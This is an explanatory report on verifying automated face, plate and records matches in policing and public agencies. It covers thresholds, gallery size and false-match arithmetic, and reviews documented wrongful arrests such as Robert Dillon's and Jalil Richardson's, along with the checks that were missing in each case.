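# Verifying automated identity and record matches in policing and public agencies when speed is demanded

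## What an automated match is and what has to be verified

Police forces and public agencies use software to search large collections of photographs, names, number plates and case files. The software compares something new, such as a face in a shop's security video or the details on a benefit claim, with the existing records and reports the ones that resemble it. That report is an automated match. It gives a possible identity, usually within seconds, and a person then has to check whether it is right before an officer makes an arrest or an office stops a payment. Mistakes have put innocent people in jail. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 because of bad face matches.

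### How a face search works

The search begins with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a street or doorbell camera. The software finds the face and converts it to a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. It then compares this template with the template of every picture in the gallery, a collection of stored images labelled with names, and gives each pair a similarity score. A higher score means the two templates are more alike, but the score is not the probability that both images show the same person.

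Photographs of the same person tend to score higher than photographs of different people, but the ranges overlap because some strangers look alike and some pictures are bad. Whoever runs the system therefore has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches (reported matches between two different people) but misses more of the people police are looking for. The British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lets police set the balance according to operational circumstances. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that when British police raised the threshold on their national database in 2024, both false and successful matches fell, and that the chiefs' council lowered it again that November after feedback from officers.

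The risk of a false match also grows with the size of the gallery. A passport gate compares the traveller only with the photograph in the passport, while a police search compares the probe image with every image in the gallery. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern software has a false positive rate below 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million comparisons, on images typical of government use, and misses fewer than 1 per cent of true pairs. At exactly one in a million, a search of 40 million images would still produce 40 false matches on average. This estimate is rough, and a blurred probe image would change the rate, but it shows why a search of a large gallery needs a higher threshold than a passport gate to give the same protection.

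Police systems commonly return a ranked list of candidates, the people whose stored images score highest, and leave the choice to a reviewer. Software that always returns the top twenty, for example, will do so whether or not the culprit is among them. When the real suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, as the complaint in a Florida lawsuit points out, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026).

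The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, gives the best accuracy figure for the British system, a success rate of over 99 per cent at the setting that police used. The rate applies only to searches in which the right person's image was in the gallery. An investigator trying to identify an unknown face does not know whether that person's image is in the gallery.

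### The size of the galleries and the number of searches

The sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, runs one of the longest-running police face databases in the United States. It holds some 40 million images, including about 15 million mugshots and about 25 million driver's licence photographs, and 221 local, state and federal agencies can search it, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. The Georgetown University study *Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) counted 33 million faces and 243 agencies, which together ran close to 8,000 searches a month. The licence photographs are the important part of the total because they mean a Floridian can become a candidate in a criminal investigation just by having a driver's licence.

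Britain's national gallery has a narrower source, the custody images that police take of people they detain. The Police National Database, which forces across the United Kingdom share, contains about 19 million searchable custody images. The Home Office *Summary* gives around 25,000 face searches a month, and the government's factsheet, also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), gives "over 25,000". Use has grown fast. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* (2023) reports a little over 85,000 searches in all of 2022, while the police inspectorate's more recent figure, reported by Biometric Update, is more than 300,000 requests a year across UK law enforcement. Two forces each made over 25,000 in the year to March 2026, and several made fewer than a thousand.

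All of these figures count searches. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge how effectively they used the tool, so it is much harder to find out how many searches ended in the arrest of the right person or the wrong one.

### Four kinds of match

Police run a retrospective search after an offence to identify an unknown person in an image. They start without a suspect, so when the search returns a name, a resemblance may be all that connects that person to the offence. The other kinds of match all start with more information.

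A live alert is for someone police already have a reason to find. Police draw up a watchlist for an operation, a camera on a van or lamppost films the street, and software compares each passing face with the list. If a score passes the threshold, a nearby officer receives both images and decides whether they show the same person. Thirteen British forces had used such cameras by November 2025, and deployments in London led to more than 1,300 arrests of wanted people between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the factsheet. Watchlists may also include missing and vulnerable people, so not everyone on them is liable to arrest. South Wales and Gwent police use a similar tool, a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone already stopped and try to identify them.

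A plate or warrant hit is a match between two pieces of text. A plate reader photographs a passing car, converts the plate into characters and looks them up in a list of vehicles that police want to find. A records check does much the same with a name and date of birth that an officer types in. A text match can be just as wrong as a face match, even though it feels more reliable. The plate reader may misread a letter, two people may share a name and date of birth, or the agency that entered the record may have failed to cancel it. Hit confirmation, which means asking that agency whether the record is still valid and concerns the person stopped, exists largely to catch records that should have been cancelled.

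The remaining kind of match links a person to an administrative file. A benefits office, for example, might compare its claimants with a register of deaths or another agency's wage records, using names, birth dates and identity numbers. The match may not involve a crime, but it can lead the office to stop a payment, which can affect a household as quickly as an arrest.

### Three questions for verification

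Whatever the software compared, the person who checks the match has to answer three questions separately, because answering one doesn't answer the others. Do both images or records belong to the same person? Is the stored record correct and current? Did that person do the thing in question?

In an invented case, a thief takes a purse from a café at half past two. The manager gives the police a still from the security camera, but the camera's clock runs twenty minutes fast, so the man in the picture is a customer who bought a coffee and left before the thief arrived. A face search ranks the customer's licence photograph first. The reviewer compares the two images carefully and correctly concludes that they show the same man. His name and address are up to date. But he is innocent, and studying his face further would not reveal that. Somebody has to check the clock or ask what the picture shows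 him doing.

In a similar case in Jacksonville, Biometric Update reports, police ran a search on photographs and arrested the man who appeared in them. A sex offender had copied the photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer as pictures of himself. The match was correct, so better software would have identified the same innocent man with more confidence.

The record itself gets less attention than it should. A stored photograph may carry a false name that someone gave at an earlier arrest, or a warrant may have lapsed. Some records should already have been deleted. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press notice from HMICFRS, the British police inspectorate, describes custody images that forces kept in breach of existing rules. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*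 reports that these images had remained available to face searches.

The questions take a different form for each kind of match.

| Kind of match | Identity | Record | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search | Does the probe image show the candidate? | Does the stored name belong to the stored face? | Does the image show the offender, and what else ties the candidate to the offence? |
| Live alert | Is the passer-by the person on the watchlist? | Do the police or a court still want that person? | What is the ground for arrest, if there is one? |
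| Plate or warrant hit | Did the reader get the plate right? Is the person stopped the one on the warrant? | Has the agency withdrawn the warrant or recovered the car? | What links this driver to the reason for the entry? |
| Person and file | Do the two entries describe one person? | Is the date of death or the wage figure right? | Does the fact in the file justify stopping the payment? |

### From lead to arrest

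An investigative lead is a reason to look into somebody, but it proves nothing about that person. British police likewise class face search results as intelligence rather than evidence. Probable cause is the level of evidence that United States law requires for an arrest or a warrant. It requires facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that this individual committed the offence, but it is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

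Senior police officers say that a face match alone is not probable cause. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office has had to answer for wrongful arrests, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face hit as probable cause, Reason reports. The Pinellas sheriff's office went further in its response to a lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It argued that results are never "matches", that independent investigation is required, and that liability rests solely with the officer who wrongly found probable cause. The office had an interest in arguing this because it was a defendant. Its position also leaves the agency that receives a name with the whole burden of checking it.

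A face match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of British officers were wrong or unsure about this, according to Biometric Update. Inspectors found the weakest understanding among less experienced investigators, who Biometric Update notes are also more likely to request searches.

Several people handle a name between the search and the arrest, sometimes in different agencies. In November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had security video of an unknown man in a McDonald's. WUSF reports that they sent it to the sheriff's office in neighbouring Jacksonville, which ran it through the Pinellas system and got a name.

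The officer who requests a search can stop the process first, by deciding that the image is too poor to use. The rules did little to restrain that officer, at least in 2016. Perpetual Line-Up reports that users of the Pinellas system did not need reasonable suspicion to run a search. The reviewer comes next and can reject every candidate on the list. In Britain, the reviewer is a specially trained operator who passes on a match only after confirming it.

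The investigator who receives the name looks at the images again and is supposed to weigh all the other evidence. The investigator is best placed to catch a mistake because the reviewer has only two pictures, while the investigator can find out where the candidate was that day, speak to an employer, or drop the candidate. LBC reports that British inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

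If the investigator goes ahead, the case may reach a prosecutor, who can refuse to support a warrant or a charge and send the file back for more work. A prosecutor can also drop the charges later, but by then the suspect may have spent weeks in jail. A judge can refuse to sign the warrant, but the judge works mainly from the investigator's sworn statement and has little reason to refuse if it leaves out the poor image or the alibi. When police arrest without a warrant, a judge considers the grounds only afterwards.

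Arresting officers check that the person at the door is the one named in the warrant, and they can hold back if it is somebody else. But if the software proposed the wrong man and everyone before them accepted the match, the check will succeed and they will arrest him. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, makes the related point that an identification does not become stronger when agencies copy it from one another.

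With a live alert, much of this happens during a short encounter on the street. The officer who compares the two images may also decide on the arrest, and under the British factsheet must establish reasonable grounds that the person is responsible for an offence and that an arrest is justified. A prosecutor or judge may never see a match with an administrative file. If the match is wrong, the claimant may be the first to notice, when the payment does not arrive.

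## Known wrongful detentions and the check missing in each

In most publicly known wrongful arrests, police had evidence on file pointing away from the suspect, or could have got it with a phone call. Much of the detail comes from lawsuits and the arrested people's lawyers. Courts have tested only some of it, and several police forces dispute it.

### Suspects who lived far from the crime

Police wanted a man who had twice asked a girl under twelve to leave the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. The search returned the name of Robert Dillon, who catches crabs for a living in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents Dillon in a lawsuit, and the account that follows is his side, taken from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

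An officer used his phone to photograph the security video on the restaurant's computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe these photographs, which show the man's face at an angle and partly in shadow, were the probe images. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office submitted the images and emailed the result to the investigator in Jacksonville Beach, who recorded "a 93% match on facial features" in his notes. The number was a similarity score, not a probability. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the software returned or how they scored.

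The investigator already knew from the restaurant's manager that the suspect was a regular customer, which was very unlikely for someone living five hours away. He rang Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had had skin cancer and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Four weeks later an analyst searched the county's plate-reader records and found neither of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the offence, the day before or the day after. This was weak evidence, since he could have travelled in another car, but it was consistent with what he had said. The investigator did not compare the scar with the video. The lawyers believe nobody asked McDonald's for its order records, though the suspect had apparently ordered online or through the app and might have left a phone number or card details.

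Instead, the investigator arranged a photo line-up. An officer showed the manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 per cent sure. She had been busy that night and had not followed the whole exchange with the girl. Police never showed the girl any photographs. No one worked on the case for the next six months. When the investigator applied for a warrant, he left out the regular customer, the phone call and the plate search.

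A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in jail and pledged his truck's title to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. Jacksonville Beach police have said only that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides on them. The Jacksonville sheriff's office declined to discuss the lawsuit while it is pending, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*.

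An investigation by the same sheriff's office put Jalil Richardson in jail for 86 days. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville reported that he had paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. Police had security video and a copy of the false Georgia identity card the seller had supplied, according to Atlanta Black Star's *I Lost Everything* (2026). The software returned Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as a match with a score of 85 per cent. The buyer and his brother, who had been at the sale, each picked Richardson out of a photo line-up.

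Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* reports that prosecutors considered the score and the two identifications enough for probable cause. Richardson says that nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. He learned of the warrant when he called police to his home about an unrelated disturbance, he says in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*. His lawyer showed police time cards that put him at work in Charlotte when the seller handed over the car, but Atlanta Black Star reports that neither the police nor the prosecutors were satisfied. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and, by Reason's count, another 53 in Jacksonville. By the time prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his ten children.

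The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that it was "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor" in the arrest, because the search had only suggested a possible suspect. The two witnesses had each spent about half an hour with the seller, and a judge later found probable cause.

This defence has some weight, because the brothers saw the seller for half an hour and viewed the line-ups at different times. But Richardson was in the line-up because software had found him similar to the seller. A witness might pick him because he remembered the seller well and Richardson looked like him, and both witnesses could make that mistake. The time cards were better evidence because they did not depend on Richardson's appearance.

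Kimberlee Williams spent about six months in jail, and the detectives who sought her arrest relied on their own comparison of pictures. According to Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, which represents her, someone posed as account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties in December 2019 and January 2020 and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank sent an image from the security video to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The bank told detectives in the first county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Detectives in the other two counties were told only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case.

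Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, and the location tags on her social media posts would have supported this. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the accounts, and her lawyers say no detective followed it up. The detectives compared the two faces and thought they looked similar. In June 2021 Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma, where guards checked her identity and found the warrants. She was jailed in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties. After prosecutors dropped the last charges that December, she was released with no phone or money, halfway across the country from home.

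Distance should have raised the same doubt in an English case that became public in 2026. Thames Valley Police wanted a man for a burglary in Milton Keynes. A search of the Police National Database using a CCTV image returned Alvi Choudhury, who lives over 100 miles away in Southampton. This account comes from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Iain Gould. Choudhury had no convictions, and police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him once before. The photograph was taken more than four years before the burglary. Government tests had also found higher rates of false matches for Asian men and for people in their twenties, and Gould places Choudhury in both groups.

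Hampshire police arrested him at Thames Valley's request and held him for almost ten hours. When the officers who came to interview him saw him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. An officer could have made the same comparison on his doorstep. The association that represents England's police and crime commissioners had earlier said there was no evidence that bias in this search tool had caused harm in any individual case, which it attributed more to luck than to design.

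### Resemblance as the only link

Robert Williams lived near the crime, so checking the distance would not have exposed the false match, which a trained examiner had also approved. A security camera had filmed a man stealing watches from an expensive shop. Michigan's face recognition system returned hundreds of photographs as possible matches, and Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the state, chose Williams's. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her 2023 testimony that she had "loved" the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. She may well have described those features correctly, since the software had selected the photographs for their likeness to the thief, but Williams was not the thief.

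Detroit police followed the search with a photo line-up and arrested Williams in January 2020. He spent about 30 hours in custody. The Michigan State Police would not discuss the mistake, but its spokeswoman said the agency counts on detectives to find supporting evidence for any lead it sends them. The detectives had little evidence beyond the lead and a line-up built on it. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant for anyone software had identified.

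A face search compares only faces, so height, build and tattoos can rule out a candidate whose face looks similar. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, according to Yu and Wessler. A heavy coat might explain some of the weight difference, but police should not have arrested him until someone had explained the difference in height. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect.

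In September 2023, police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's software matched him with a man the casino had banned. Police had Killinger's genuine driver's licence, which gave a different identity from the banned man's. The arresting officer suggested that a conspiracy involving somebody at the state's licensing department might explain the discrepancy, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. A detective later watched police video of the banned man and saw that he and Killinger were different people. Court records show that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

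### The right face and the wrong man

The Jacksonville man whose photographs a sex offender had copied is a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager and father of two. The offender used two of the photographs on the dating app Skout while writing to an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. Police ran the pictures through the Pinellas gallery and arrested the man on the match alone, according to a report by the news service Florida Trib, summarised by Biometric Update. He lost his job, and after he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby at the time.

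Anybody can copy a photograph, so the picture on a dating profile is weak evidence of who is writing the messages. The police needed to find out who controlled the account, for example by asking the company for the account's registration details and login IP addresses. They could have done this before running a face search.

In July 2024 Miami police accused Jason Vernau of cashing a fraudulent cheque for $36,000 at a branch of Truist, a bank. He too was the man in the picture, but he had been in the branch that day to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong video, according to a prosecutor's summary obtained by the Washington Post. His lawyer says police never checked the time of the transaction or looked at Vernau's bank accounts. Vernau spent three days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. A Miami police spokesman said the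 department had opened an internal investigation.

### What police records show about checking

Individual cases cannot show how widespread the practice is. The nearest thing to a survey is a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025. Its reporters used government contracts, press reports and public records requests to identify 75 police departments that use face recognition. Forty of these shared records of cases in which a search had led to an arrest. The records from 17 had too little detail to tell whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the other 23 departments, 15, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them with the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

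The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, so it does not show what share of arrests lacked evidence. It also covers only departments that kept detailed records and released them, and others may check more or less carefully. Not all the people arrested were innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the Washington Post published its findings. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the officers' judgement: "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods."

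In practice those methods were often very limited. Officers commonly confirmed a match by comparing the two faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo line-up, according to a summary of the investigation in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. In both cases, a person is again judging whether two faces look alike, after software has already picked out a similar face.

Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail in Missouri after a line-up of this kind. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St Louis, and a small camera on a parked bus had filmed them. A hood and surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. After months without progress, a detective ran a still of that man against a gallery of more than 250,000 mugshots, although the system's manual calls for a high-quality image. The software returned several candidates, and the detective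 built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent tie to the station.

Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and told police he remembered very little. Body-camera video shows him putting Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointing to another man. A detective then encouraged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap. Feldman changed his choice to Gatlin, and the detective accepted it. Gatlin could not pay the $75,000 bond. He spent part of his time in jail because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024 a judge watched the video and threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Asked in court whether this was a reliable way to identify a suspect, the lead detective answered, "I do not." A spokeswoman for the St Louis County police said the agency trains officers to develop independent evidence and requires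 a supervisor to review such cases.

Gatlin's was one of eight wrongful arrests that the Washington Post examined, and all eight cases were dismissed. Lazzaro (2025), in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased*, reports that police did not check alibis in six cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, and ignored evidence that contradicted their theory in two. Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, a digest of the same investigation, adds that police relied on problematic witness statements in six. These failings overlap and total 22 across the eight cases, or nearly three per arrest. Police would usually have had to correct more than one to be sure of preventing the arrest, but a single alibi check would often have been enough.

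The contrary evidence was strongest in the case of Nijeer Parks, whom police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested for robbery in 2019. Fingerprints and DNA from the scene pointed to another man, but Yu and Wessler write that the police did not wait for the results. Parks spent ten days in jail, and Woodbridge later paid him $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

### The cases side by side

The table lists 19 arrests that followed a face match, 18 of them in the United States. Some entries are still disputed. Fargo, North Dakota, denies that its investigators relied on the match alone in Angela Lipps's case, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. A federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss the claim in Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Kentucky detective, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit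 Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports, but the case has not been decided. The table marks a missing check as "alleged" when the source is the suspect's own legal team or complaint.

| Person and arrest | Time held or outcome | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | 10 days; $300,000 settlement | His alibi; DNA and fingerprints from the scene |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | 3 days; charges dropped | His tattooed arms against the suspect's |
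| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | About 30 hours; $300,000 settlement | Any evidence beyond resemblance |
| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, for Maryland police, 2021 | 6 months; charges dropped | Whether she had been in Maryland; the name on the cheque (alleged) |
| Christopher Gatlin, St Louis, 2021 | 16 months; charges dropped | Quality of the probe image; any sign that he had been at the station |
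| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland, 2022 | Freed after a probation officer retracted his identification | Whether he had been at his sister-in-law's house, as he said |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, for Louisiana police, 2022 | Sued for malicious prosecution | Whether he had ever been to Louisiana (alleged) |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | Sued for wrongful arrest | Whether the suspect was, like her, eight months pregnant (alleged) |
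| Jason Killinger, Reno, 2023 | Casino settled; suit against the city continues | His genuine licence; police video of the banned man |
| Jason Vernau, Miami, 2024 | 3 days; case dropped | The time of his transaction; his bank accounts (alleged) |
| Robert Dillon, Fort Myers, for Jacksonville Beach police, 2024 | One night; charges dropped | His whereabouts; his scar; the restaurant's order records (alleged) |
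| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Charges dropped in 2025 | Whether he was at the bank when somebody presented the cheque (alleged) |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Phoenix, 2024 | Case became public in 2026 | Not established |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | Case became public in August 2025 | His height and weight (alleged) |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, for Fargo police, 2025 | 6 months; charges dismissed | Whether she had been in North Dakota (alleged; city denies wrongdoing) |
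| Beau Burgess, Orlando, 2025 | Case became public in 2026 | Not established |
| Jalil Richardson, Charlotte, for Jacksonville sheriff | 86 days; charges dropped in May 2026 | His work records |
| Unnamed man, Jacksonville | Bail; court order to live apart from his children | Who controlled the dating account |
| Alvi Choudhury, Southampton, for Thames Valley Police | Almost 10 hours; released | His whereabouts; his present appearance against the still (alleged) |

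The most common missing check was of the suspect's whereabouts, in ten of the 19 cases. In six of those, the suspect lived far from the crime. The next most common was a check for physical differences, missing in the cases of Oliver, Woodruff, Trevis Williams and Dillon. In the cases of Vernau and the unnamed Jacksonville man, the missing check was how the picture was connected to the offence.

In more than half of the 15 cases that the ACLU counts, police held a photo line-up after the face match and the witness chose the wrong person. A rule that requires only some further step after a match would not have prevented those arrests.

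### Why the count of 15 is neither a total nor a rate

The ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by 10 June 2026, when it announced Dillon's lawsuit in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The count covers people whom police arrested because of an incorrect match. It excludes Vernau and the unnamed Jacksonville man because the software had identified them correctly. It also omits Vizcay Osorio, although police arrested him in 2024.

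The list also leaves out disputed cases from before 2019. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used a poor photograph and a low-scoring match to arrest Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. Lynch maintained that the match was false, and it is still unknown whether he was right. According to the ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case, he could not get enough information from the prosecution to challenge the system.

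Cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026. The number of known arrests from 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably rise, even if police change their practices now.

Some cases may never be discovered, because the person arrested does not know that police used software. When the Washington Post investigated, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure. Police often wrote in reports only that the suspect "has been identified". According to the Online Journalism Awards summary, officers in Austin and San Francisco, which had restricted the technology, asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. This makes the use of the software even harder to trace.

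The known cases probably also over-represent people who can prove where they were. Richardson had time cards. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family on the morning of the assault, but police came to him eight months later and he had no proof. Someone in his position with a less persistent lawyer might have accepted a plea bargain, and would then appear in the records as a correct match. The table may therefore exaggerate how often a simple alibi check would have prevented the arrest, since innocent people without an alibi are less likely to be in it.

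The rate of wrongful arrests cannot be calculated without the number of arrests that followed a face match, and most departments do not have to report even that they use the software. Clearview AI, which sells such software, told potential investors that 3,100 American police departments used its product. The number of searches would be a poor substitute because many searches do not lead to an arrest. According to Yu and Wessler, supporters of the technology called Robert Williams's arrest an isolated mistake when he sued Detroit in 2021. Fourteen other known cases make that claim hard to defend, but they are not enough to tell whether police wrongly arrest one in ten of the people they find this way or one in ten thousand.

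## Working out how likely a match is to be right

Anyone can estimate how often a face search will produce the wrong name, even though the wrongful arrests that follow face matches cannot yet be counted. The estimate requires the size of the gallery, the rate at which the software confuses two strangers, the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and the chance that the software finds him if he is there, but not the similarity score that police tend to quote.

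### Why a score of 93 per cent is not a 93 per cent chance

The "93% match" in Robert Dillon's file was a number on a scale chosen by the software's developer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition, says such scores cannot be read as probabilities. According to its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some developers score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 and others from 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a score often changes with a new version of the software.

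*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, lists the scores that four programs gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent programs gave the pair 6,804 and 0.41, both strong matches. A program from 2014 gave 0.56, a failed match on its scale. Another from 2014 gave 2,521, but nearly half of all pairs of strangers would have scored as high with that program.

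The useful number is therefore the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above a given threshold. An investigator who knew this rate at a threshold of 93, for the version of the software that ran the search, could begin to judge how strongly a score of 93 supported the match.

The false match rate is how often people other than the one sought score this high. Police need to know how likely a person with such a score is to be the wrong one, and that depends on how many other people the software has searched. A false match rate of one in a million therefore does not mean that the chance of having the wrong person is one in a million.

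### From one comparison to 40 million

The false positive rate per search is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. If each comparison is independent of the others, it follows from the false match rate (FMR) and the number of images (N):

false positive rate per search = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

While the result is small, it is close to N multiplied by the false match rate.

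With 40 million images and a false match rate of one in a million, a search returns 40 false candidates on average, and practically every search returns at least one. At a rate of one in 100 million, the average falls to 0.4, and the chance of at least one false candidate is 33 per cent. This is below 40 per cent because some searches return two or more.

Suppose that police run 1,000 searches at this second setting. The culprit is in the gallery in half of them, and the software finds him in 90 per cent of those, so 450 searches return the right person. Of the other 550 searches, 33 per cent, or 181, return a wrong name, and the rest return nobody. Police therefore receive 631 names, of which about 71 per cent are right. The other 29 per cent or so belong to innocent people, even though the software confuses two strangers only once in 100 million comparisons.

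The 71 per cent is an average over all the names, and the chance that a particular candidate is right can be very different once police take into account what they know about that person. Wrong candidates come from all over a statewide gallery, while many offenders live near the crime. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 2 per cent of the right candidates and half of the wrong ones live 300 miles away, as Dillon did. Nine of the 450 right names and about 91 of the 181 wrong ones would then belong to people who live that far away, so a match with one of them would have only a 9 per cent chance of being right. This is why police should have given so much weight to distance in Dillon's case.

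### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that the software compares the probe image with each stored image separately. Many programs do, but NIST warns that others adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, or use an index to avoid most of the comparisons. With some of these programs, false positives hardly increase as the gallery grows, so the formula would overestimate them. A force can find out whether this is true of its own software only by testing the search itself.

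Some people are also easier to confuse with each other than others. An identical twin in the gallery can produce a false match even at a high threshold, and identical twins make up 0.7 per cent of the US population, according to Grother. Test figures may not cover twins. Edakoth and colleagues, for example, removed comparisons of twins from their data.

The chance that a match is right depends most on how many people in the gallery belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but barely affects searches for women. If a developer measured its false match rate on pairs of the same sex, age and origin, police should multiply that rate by the number of people in the gallery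 who share those traits with the person in the probe image. Multiplying by all 40 million would exaggerate the risk of a false match.

The 71 per cent also depends on the true match always outranking the false ones. If a false candidate came first whenever both appeared, only 48 per cent of the top names would be right, so the real figure lies somewhere between. Large galleries push it down. Earlier research that Argueta and colleagues review found that the scores of the best lookalikes rise as a gallery grows, while the scores of true matches stay about the same. (The closer lookalikes can also mislead a witness who later sees them in a photo line-up.)

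### How the answer changes with the inputs

How likely a match is to be right depends most on the chance that the culprit is in the gallery, which police seldom know. If that chance is one in ten instead of one in two, the same software at the same threshold returns 90 right names and 300 wrong ones, so a match has a 23 per cent chance of being right. A burglar with a local record may well be in a mugshot gallery, while a fraudster passing through from another state probably isn't. A force could roughly estimate the chance from cases it solved with fingerprints or DNA, by checking how many of those offenders were in the gallery at the time of the offence.

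A poor image makes a match less likely to be right in two ways. If blur or shadow means that the software finds only half of the culprits who are in the gallery, the 71 per cent chance drops to 50 per cent. If the software also becomes ten times as likely to confuse strangers, it drops to 25 per cent.

Adding driver's licence photographs to the gallery also gives police more chances of finding the culprit, but more chances of naming an innocent person who looks like him. Suppose that the culprit is among the 15 million mugshots in the Pinellas County collection in 40 per cent of cases, and somewhere in the whole collection, including the licence photographs, in 50 per cent. In 1,000 searches, police using only the mugshots would find 360 offenders instead of 450, but they would name 89 innocent people instead of 181, and 80 per cent of the names would be right.

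Raising the threshold involves a similar trade-off. In the table, the gallery is again the full 40 million, and the culprit is in it for 500 of 1,000 searches. The software is assumed to find 95, 90 and then 80 per cent of those culprits as the threshold rises. These percentages are illustrative, since the true ones depend on the software and the images.

| False match rate at the threshold | Offenders found | Offenders in the gallery but missed | Innocent people named first | Searches that return nobody | Share of names that are right |
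|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 475 | 25 | 515 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 | 50 | 181 | 369 | 71% |
| 1 in a billion | 400 | 100 | 24 | 576 | 94% |

The first increase in the threshold misses 25 offenders and spares 334 innocent people a false match, about 13 for each offender missed. The second misses 50 more offenders and spares about 158 more innocent people, or about three for each offender. How high to set the threshold is a policy decision, and British police have argued over it.

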